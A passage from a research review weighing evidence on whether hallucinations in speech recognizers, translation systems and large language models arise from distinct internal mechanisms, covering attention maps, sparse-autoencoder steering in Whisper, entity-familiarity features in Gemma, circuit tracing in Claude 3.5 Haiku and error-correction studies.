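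Speech recognizers built on language models show something like the frozen pattern in translation. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* gives an example from Voxtral in which attention moves steadily through the recording during a correct transcript but falls back to the first moments during a hallucinated one. For Voxtral on parliamentary speeches, an attention-based classifier for detecting hallucinations scored 0.67 on a metric that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.44 for the best uncertainty measure. On noisy telephone calls, uncertainty measures worked better for the other model tested, Qwen2-Audio.

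This study can't show whether hallucinations differ from ordinary errors in kind or only in severity, because the researchers counted a transcript as hallucinated if its word error rate and its score for change of meaning added up to more than 0.7. A bad enough mishearing passes that threshold as easily as an invention.

### Changing what Whisper does with noise

The most dramatic results come from experiments that alter a model's internal states. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Whisper from producing text for recordings in which nobody speaks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. For Whisper small, it had 6,144 features, with 50 active at a time.

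The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict from these features which non-speech recordings Whisper will treat as speech.
2. Pick the 25 features that matter most to the prediction.
3. Shift those features in the last layer of the encoder while Whisper runs.

The hallucination rate fell from 72.6% to 14.1%. For Whisper large v3, a similar change to two layers reduced it from 86.9% to 27.3%.

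The rate is an indirect measure because it counts recordings that pass Whisper's built-in test for speech, and nobody checked the text. Damaging the model can also lower the rate. When Aparin and colleagues applied the same change to the first layer, the rate dropped to 0.9%, but the word error rate on real English speech rose above 100%. Changing the last layer did much less damage in English, raising the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings from 3.5% to 4.5%. In Chinese, however, the share of wrong characters more than tripled, from 22% to 79% on one collection and from 27% to 93% on another. Aparin and colleagues attribute this partly to the autoencoder, which probably had no Chinese speech in its training data.

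They compare their method with *Calm-Whisper*, which targets a few attention components in the decoder of Whisper large v3.

| Change to Whisper large v3 | Hallucination rate on city noises | Word error rate on clear speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.1% |
| Switch off the components | 24.1% | 3.6% |
| Retrain the components | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Shift features in the last encoder layer | 30.7% | 2.4% |

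Retraining removes most inventions and hardly affects ordinary errors, but this doesn't clearly meet the third standard, because the inventions and the errors come from different recordings. The retraining used noise for which the right answer was an empty transcript, so Whisper may just have become better at recognizing that nobody is speaking. That wouldn't help with an "okay" invented in the middle of a conversation.

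Non-speech recordings can't settle the question because they contain no words to mishear, so there are no ordinary errors to compare the inventions with. Aparin and colleagues' classifier separates noise that Whisper transcribes as speech from noise that it doesn't. The same experiments would be much more useful on conversational speech if annotators counted inventions and mishearings separately before and after each change.

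### Skipping a layer

In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) skipped one encoder block, or group of layers, at a time while two Nvidia recognizers transcribed real speech. The encoders have 18 and 17 blocks. Skipping a block in the middle made little difference. When they skipped the last block, the share of transcripts with no run of four words in common with the reference text rose by 94 to 99 percentage points in one recognizer and by 42 to 88 in the other.

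The outputs were hardly ever intelligible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, classified none of the 354 outputs from this and related experiments as a fluent fabrication. Without its last block, one recognizer mostly produced garbled fragments such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air", and the other nearly always repeated itself.

Sayed and colleagues conclude that the audio must stop guiding the text for a fluent fabrication to occur, but that this is not sufficient to produce one. The experiment supports the claim of insufficiency, while the claim of necessity follows largely from their definition of fabrications as the fluent subset of cases in which the audio no longer guides the text. They acknowledge that the study covers two English recognizers of similar design, relies on one automatic judge and one way of disabling a block, and does not show where natural fabrications come from.

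The judge's verdicts may also blur the distinction. It classified a transcript as a fabrication when "look like a dinosaur" became "look like a diamond sword". The two phrases sound much alike, so annotators working from the recording might well have called it a mishearing.

### Weighing the evidence

| Evidence | Compared with ordinary errors? | Natural outputs? | Does changing a component affect only one kind? |
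|---|---|---|---|
| Low source contribution in translation | Yes, for whole sentences | Yes | Not tested |
| Frozen source pattern in translation | Partly, as correct translations are mixed in | Yes, in the final test | Not tested |
| Whisper's decoder states | No, mishearings and correct transcripts are pooled | Yes | Not tested |
| Altered features or components in Whisper | No, the recordings contain no speech | Yes, before the change | Unclear, as inventions and errors come from different recordings |
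| Skipped encoder block | No | No | No fabrications appeared |

No study meets all three standards. Studies of translation come closest, and their evidence is strongest for sentences completely detached from the source, which are also the cases human judges agree on most. Even this evidence comes from small systems built only for translation, and it may not hold for the LLMs that now translate.

For speech, Frieske and Shi's experiment with bursts of noise is still the best evidence that hallucinations and phonetic errors have separate causes. The experiment changed the recording and the training data, so it suggests that the two have different triggers, but it does not identify a difference inside the model.

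## Whether fabrications arise differently inside large language models

When an LLM answers from memory, there is no recording or source sentence whose influence researchers could measure, so they look for internal signs of what the model has learned. The mechanistic claim is that a model uses a different internal process when it answers about something it hasn't learned than when it misuses a fact it has learned. If so, some component should behave differently in the two cases, and changing it should affect one kind of wrong answer more than the other. Most experiments instead test how a model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which is a slightly different question.

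### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's small Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database and asked the models for facts about each, such as a film's director. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

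They then used sparse autoencoders to split the model's vector at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active from the share of known names. A feature active on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. They scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one with the highest minimum score, so that it had to work for all four. They found a feature for unknown names by reversing the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

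To find out whether the features affect the model's answers, they steered it. Steering replaces an internal vector x with

x + αd,

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown names. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. Without steering, the model had declined to answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

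The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Early layers combine the words of a name at its last token, and later attention components carry facts from there to the point where the answer begins. These components paid less attention to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it. This is the closest parallel in LLMs to the loss of source influence in translation, since an unfamiliar name seems to partly disable fact recall.

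Other researchers have built on the idea. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, extracted internal directions associated with made-up facts about unknown entities and used them to steer models. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, developed a way to train the benefits of steering into a model, so that it doesn't need to be steered while it runs.

However, these experiments mainly concern whether a model answers or declines, not whether a wrong answer is invented or misremembered. Ferrando and colleagues studied wrong answers directly by comparing them with correct ones. In the earlier Gemma 2B, one feature predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 73.2%. The same feature is active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This is consistent with the idea that the model represents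 its own lack of knowledge, but the wrong answers may have included misremembered facts as well as inventions.

### Declining by default

Anthropic found a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes the method. Researchers build a "replacement model" by substituting more interpretable components for parts of the original, then graph how the replacement's features influence one another and the next word.

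Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model doesn't recognize the name. The graph suggests the following steps:

1. Features related to sports favor naming a sport.
2. The conversation format activates "can't answer" features, which favor an apology. These are active by default whenever a user asks something.
3. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
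4. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so they outweigh the sports features, and the model apologizes that it can't find a record of such a person.

If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features for the basketball player activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

To test this account, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes produced a word like "Hypothetical".

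The mechanism can also fail on its own. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. His name had weakly activated several of the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It seems to have answered because it recognized the name, whether or not it could recall a paper.

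This failure is hard to classify. The paper exists, so by the test used for citations, the model only got the author wrong. But if the model guessed a paper that suited Karpathy's field, it made up his connection to that paper. The graph helps explain why the model answered at all, but it doesn't show whether a differently worded prompt would have led the model to name one of his real papers.

Correct and invented answers also share parts of the circuit. Features specific to Jordan and a general pathway that favors naming some sport both support the answer "basketball." A sport invented for Batkin presumably relies on the general pathway alone. If so, the model produces the invented answer without the person-specific features that support a correct one, but it hardly uses a separate system for making things up.

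The account didn't predict every result. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers generally had to change features by large amounts, relative to their original values, to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Steering at normal strength

Large changes are a problem because they may push a model into states that never occur in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether Ferrando and colleagues' features have this problem. They first reproduced the main result in Gemma 2 2B. When they steered with the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%.

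They then set the feature to a high value within its normal range, changing it only at the last token of the name. The model declined just 1.5 percentage points more often, which could be chance. When they set the feature at that token to the level reached in the original steering, which was higher than in any unedited question, the model declined 12 points more often.

A second test swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown names. If a feature causes the model to decline questions about unknown names, giving that feature its unknown-name value during a question about a known name should make the model decline that question too, and the reverse swap should make it decline less. The table gives each effect as a share of the difference, without any swap, in how often the model declined the two kinds of question. The "overall direction" is the average difference between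 the model's vectors for known and unknown names, which doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder.

| Signal | Model | Known name given the unknown value | Unknown name given the known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Overall direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Overall direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

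The effects of the two individual features were all small enough to be due to chance. The overall direction had much larger effects, but in opposite ways. In Llama, replacing a known name's value with one from an unknown name was nearly enough to make the model decline the question, while the reverse swap had little effect. Other components may carry the same information and compensate for the change. So there is causal evidence, using values of normal strength, that familiarity affects whether a model declines, but it doesn't depend on a single feature acting as a switch.

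Another of their tests comes closer to cases where a model errs despite having the knowledge. Over 500 pairs of questions, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used a thing's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare name for the same thing, such as "BFP4F". Copying the model's whole internal vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the value of the known-name feature recovered none. Something in the vector at the name, other than that feature, determines whether the model can use what it has learned.

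A model can also detect that a name is unfamiliar without acting on that information. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. A probe separated the two sets perfectly. Yet when the researchers steered the model along the average difference between the sets, it declined to answer less often and invented more. The invented names often look invented, so the probe might have relied partly on their form. But one attention component also separated obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly, which suggests that it tracked familiarity.

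They also compared a direction for cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", with one for refusals, such as "cannot". The cosine between them was only 0.12 in Gemma and at most 0.20 across four small models, where 1 would mean the same direction. This slight similarity may come partly from the choice of words, because the researchers used "I" and "The" to build both directions. They found that the angle does not predict how easily a behavior can be steered, so the steering results are better evidence.

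Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), extended the work to a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 81.4%, but steering with it had no effect on whether the model declined appropriately. Switching off 200 features at once raised the share of wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77%, which Vicentino calls induced confabulation. However, the model answered only 8% of questions about names labelled "known" correctly before the change and 0% after it, so it is hard to tell whether the change blocked knowledge the model could otherwise use or just made it more likely to guess.

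### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Familiarity with a name is only a rough sign that a model has learned the answer. A model may recognize Karpathy's name without having learned about any of his papers, or may have learned about one and fail to recall it. Simhi and colleagues compared these situations more directly by training probes on three small models to distinguish correct answers, errors made when the model had learned the answer, and errors made when it had not. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

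The probes were right 60–70% of the time in the harshest setting, where questions with wrong answers came first, and about 50% of the time in the milder settings. The researchers report similar results when the probes had to separate only the two kinds of error. So the models' internal states contain some information about whether an error comes from ignorance.

The difficulty of the questions might explain this correlation, though. Questions that a model never answers correctly are probably about rarer subjects than questions it always answers correctly, so a probe could do fairly well by recognizing obscure subjects, without detecting anything about how the model produced its answer. Comparing errors on equally obscure subjects would help rule this out.

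The probes also generalized to a different prompt, which contains spelling mistakes and describes Bob, a weak student who only has to pass a test. At one middle layer, probes trained in the harshest setting to recognize errors despite knowledge were on average only about 5 percentage points less accurate on Bob's answers than probes trained in Bob's setting. The researchers could also predict these errors from the vector at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. This suggests that errors despite knowledge have a recognizable internal state, but both tests compared them with correct answers and not with errors from ignorance.

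It is less clear whether the result transfers between models. Simhi and colleagues measured how many errors despite knowledge two models shared, counting only questions whose answers both models knew. Shared errors made up a fraction of between 0.1 and 0.36 of all the errors made by at least one of the two models. If each model made 100 such errors, they would share about 18 to 53. Probes trained on generic examples of true and false answers also did worse than probes trained on a model's own errors. But the researchers did not test a probe trained on one model on another, so the models could still share a mechanism that causes errors on different questions in each.

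Internal states may also indicate what kind of detail an answer gets wrong. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some sparse autoencoder features to wrong numbers and others to swapped names. These links help find errors, but they do not distinguish fabrications from ordinary errors, since a wrong number can be either.

### Which errors respond to correction

If the two kinds of error have different causes, they should respond to different remedies. Kim and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting errors. They compared errors that some rewording of the question corrects (semantic illusions) with errors that no rewording corrects (confabulations). The table gives average results for the seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, when the instructions did not invite the model to say "I don't know".

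| | Semantic illusions | Confabulations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the methods failed to flag | 35.6% | 34.2% |
| Flagged errors they corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% |

The methods detected semantic illusions and confabulations about equally often but could rarely correct a confabulation. Inviting the model to admit uncertainty barely changed the correction rates, which were 30.4% for semantic illusions and 2.2% for confabulations. But the methods then missed half of the few confabulations that remained, compared with 35.9% of the semantic illusions.

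The best signals also depended on the type of error. Methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers corrected the most semantic illusions. Methods that use the model's internal states were the best of the uncertainty-based methods at detecting and correcting confabulations, and they flagged confabulations more often than semantic illusions. Methods based on the model's stated confidence were the worst at detecting confabulations, as expected when the model states its error confidently. The internal-state group had only four methods, two of which also belonged to another group, so the comparison may depend on the particular methods as well as the signals they use.

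One objection is that the correction result is circular, because an error that no rewording fixed is unlikely to be fixed by other methods. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the rewordings only to assign labels. The correction methods saw only the original question, and the gap also appeared with methods that don't reword anything.

The reply shows that the labels did not leak into the methods, but it doesn't remove the selection effect. On the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered about 17% of the rewordings correctly, and Llama about 13%. Rewording each flagged question once, with no other intervention, would therefore correct roughly 13–17% of typical semantic illusions and practically no confabulations. This estimate is rough because it uses medians, but it suggests that the labels alone could account for half or more of the observed gap of about 26 points. Any disturbance that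 makes the model answer again will correct more errors on questions it already sometimes answers correctly.

If confabulations come from missing knowledge, methods that supply outside information should help where others fail. They corrected about 20% of confabulations, while other methods corrected almost none. This is better evidence for the distinction than the comparison between 29.5% and 3.9%, because the labels do not guarantee this result. However, the same methods corrected more semantic illusions than confabulations, even though they were supposed to provide what the model lacked. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often did not contain the missing fact.

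They also describe their labels as diagnostic tools, not inherent properties of the model. The experiments therefore support a practical distinction between errors that are easy to correct and those that are hard to correct, but they don't show that a model produces the two kinds by different processes.

### Inventions from ordinary generalization

The strongest evidence against a separate process comes from errors that look arbitrary but follow a pattern. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an irrelevant sentence before an unfinished factual statement. Llama-3 completed a statement about the original language of the film *A Secret* with "French", but wrote "Japanese" when a sentence about the Honda Civic came first.

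Cheng and colleagues explain the answer "Japanese" as a faulty generalization, though it could look made up to someone who saw only the statement about the film. The model combines the class of answer required, a language, with the country associated with Honda. In a sample of 500 candidate answers that the extra sentence introduced, 71% combined the right class of answer with a recognizable property from that sentence.

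The same thing seems to happen when the model has no good answer of its own. Asked which continent Alpha Island belongs to, it wrote just "Alpha". After a sentence about a Buddhist kingdom it wrote "Asia", and after one about Switzerland it wrote "Europe". "Asia" and "Europe" look much more like inventions than "Japanese" does, since the model had no sensible answer to begin with.

Cheng and colleagues tested how the model selects between the two sources by adding noise to the words of either the irrelevant sentence or the question, then restoring the model's internal vectors one at a time. If restoring a vector brings an answer back, that vector helps to produce it. They found one circuit that draws on the question and another that draws on the irrelevant sentence. Both were present whichever source the answer came from, and only their relative strength differed. The irrelevant sentence's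 circuit had about twice the effect of the other when the answer came from that sentence (2.28 against 1.10 in log-probability), but the two were almost equal when it came from the question (1.25 and 1.37).

They then blocked attention to the irrelevant sentence in two layers of Llama-3. This switched 465 of 1,000 answers from ones based on the irrelevant sentence to ones based on the question. It lowered the average probability of the irrelevant answer by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when they blocked attention in two random layers. Because the experiment changed specific connections and had the predicted effect, it is causal evidence that the circuits compete.

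But the experiment compares answers based on the question with answers based on the irrelevant sentence, which is different from comparing correct answers with invented ones. Llama-3 was right only 47% of the time even without the extra sentence, and an answer based on that sentence can be right by luck. The researchers also didn't separate cases like the French film, where the model had the right answer, from cases like Alpha Island. The experiment shows that an answer with no proper basis can come from the same machinery as an ordinary one, but not whether ignorance changes how that machinery works.

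This finding is compatible with the default to decline, because Cheng and colleagues used base models, which had no extra training to decline questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a plain continuation instead of replying to a user, it also completed the sentence about Michael Batkin with a sport, pickleball. Generalization may therefore supply a plausible answer of the right kind, while recognition of the name affects whether a chat model gives that answer or declines. On this view, many fabrications are distinctive because nothing stopped the model from answering.

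### Causes and correlations

| Distinction | Evidence | Models with internal or correction tests |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar or unfamiliar name | Causal for declining, but mostly with unnaturally strong changes | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Ignorance or error despite knowledge | Correlation from probes | Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B |
| Confabulation or semantic illusion | Different response to correction, partly because of how the labels work | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B |
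| Answer from an irrelevant sentence or from the question | Causal, with both circuits present in either case | Llama-3 8B |

None of these experiments changes a component at normal strength and then counts invented and misremembered answers separately. Researchers could do this by swapping the overall familiarity direction between matched questions from the set that Simhi and colleagues labeled. If the two kinds of error arise through separate paths, making an unfamiliar subject seem familiar should produce more answers where the model lacks the knowledge, but leave errors where it has the knowledge largely unchanged. If both rose, the direction would look more like a general control on how readily the model answers.
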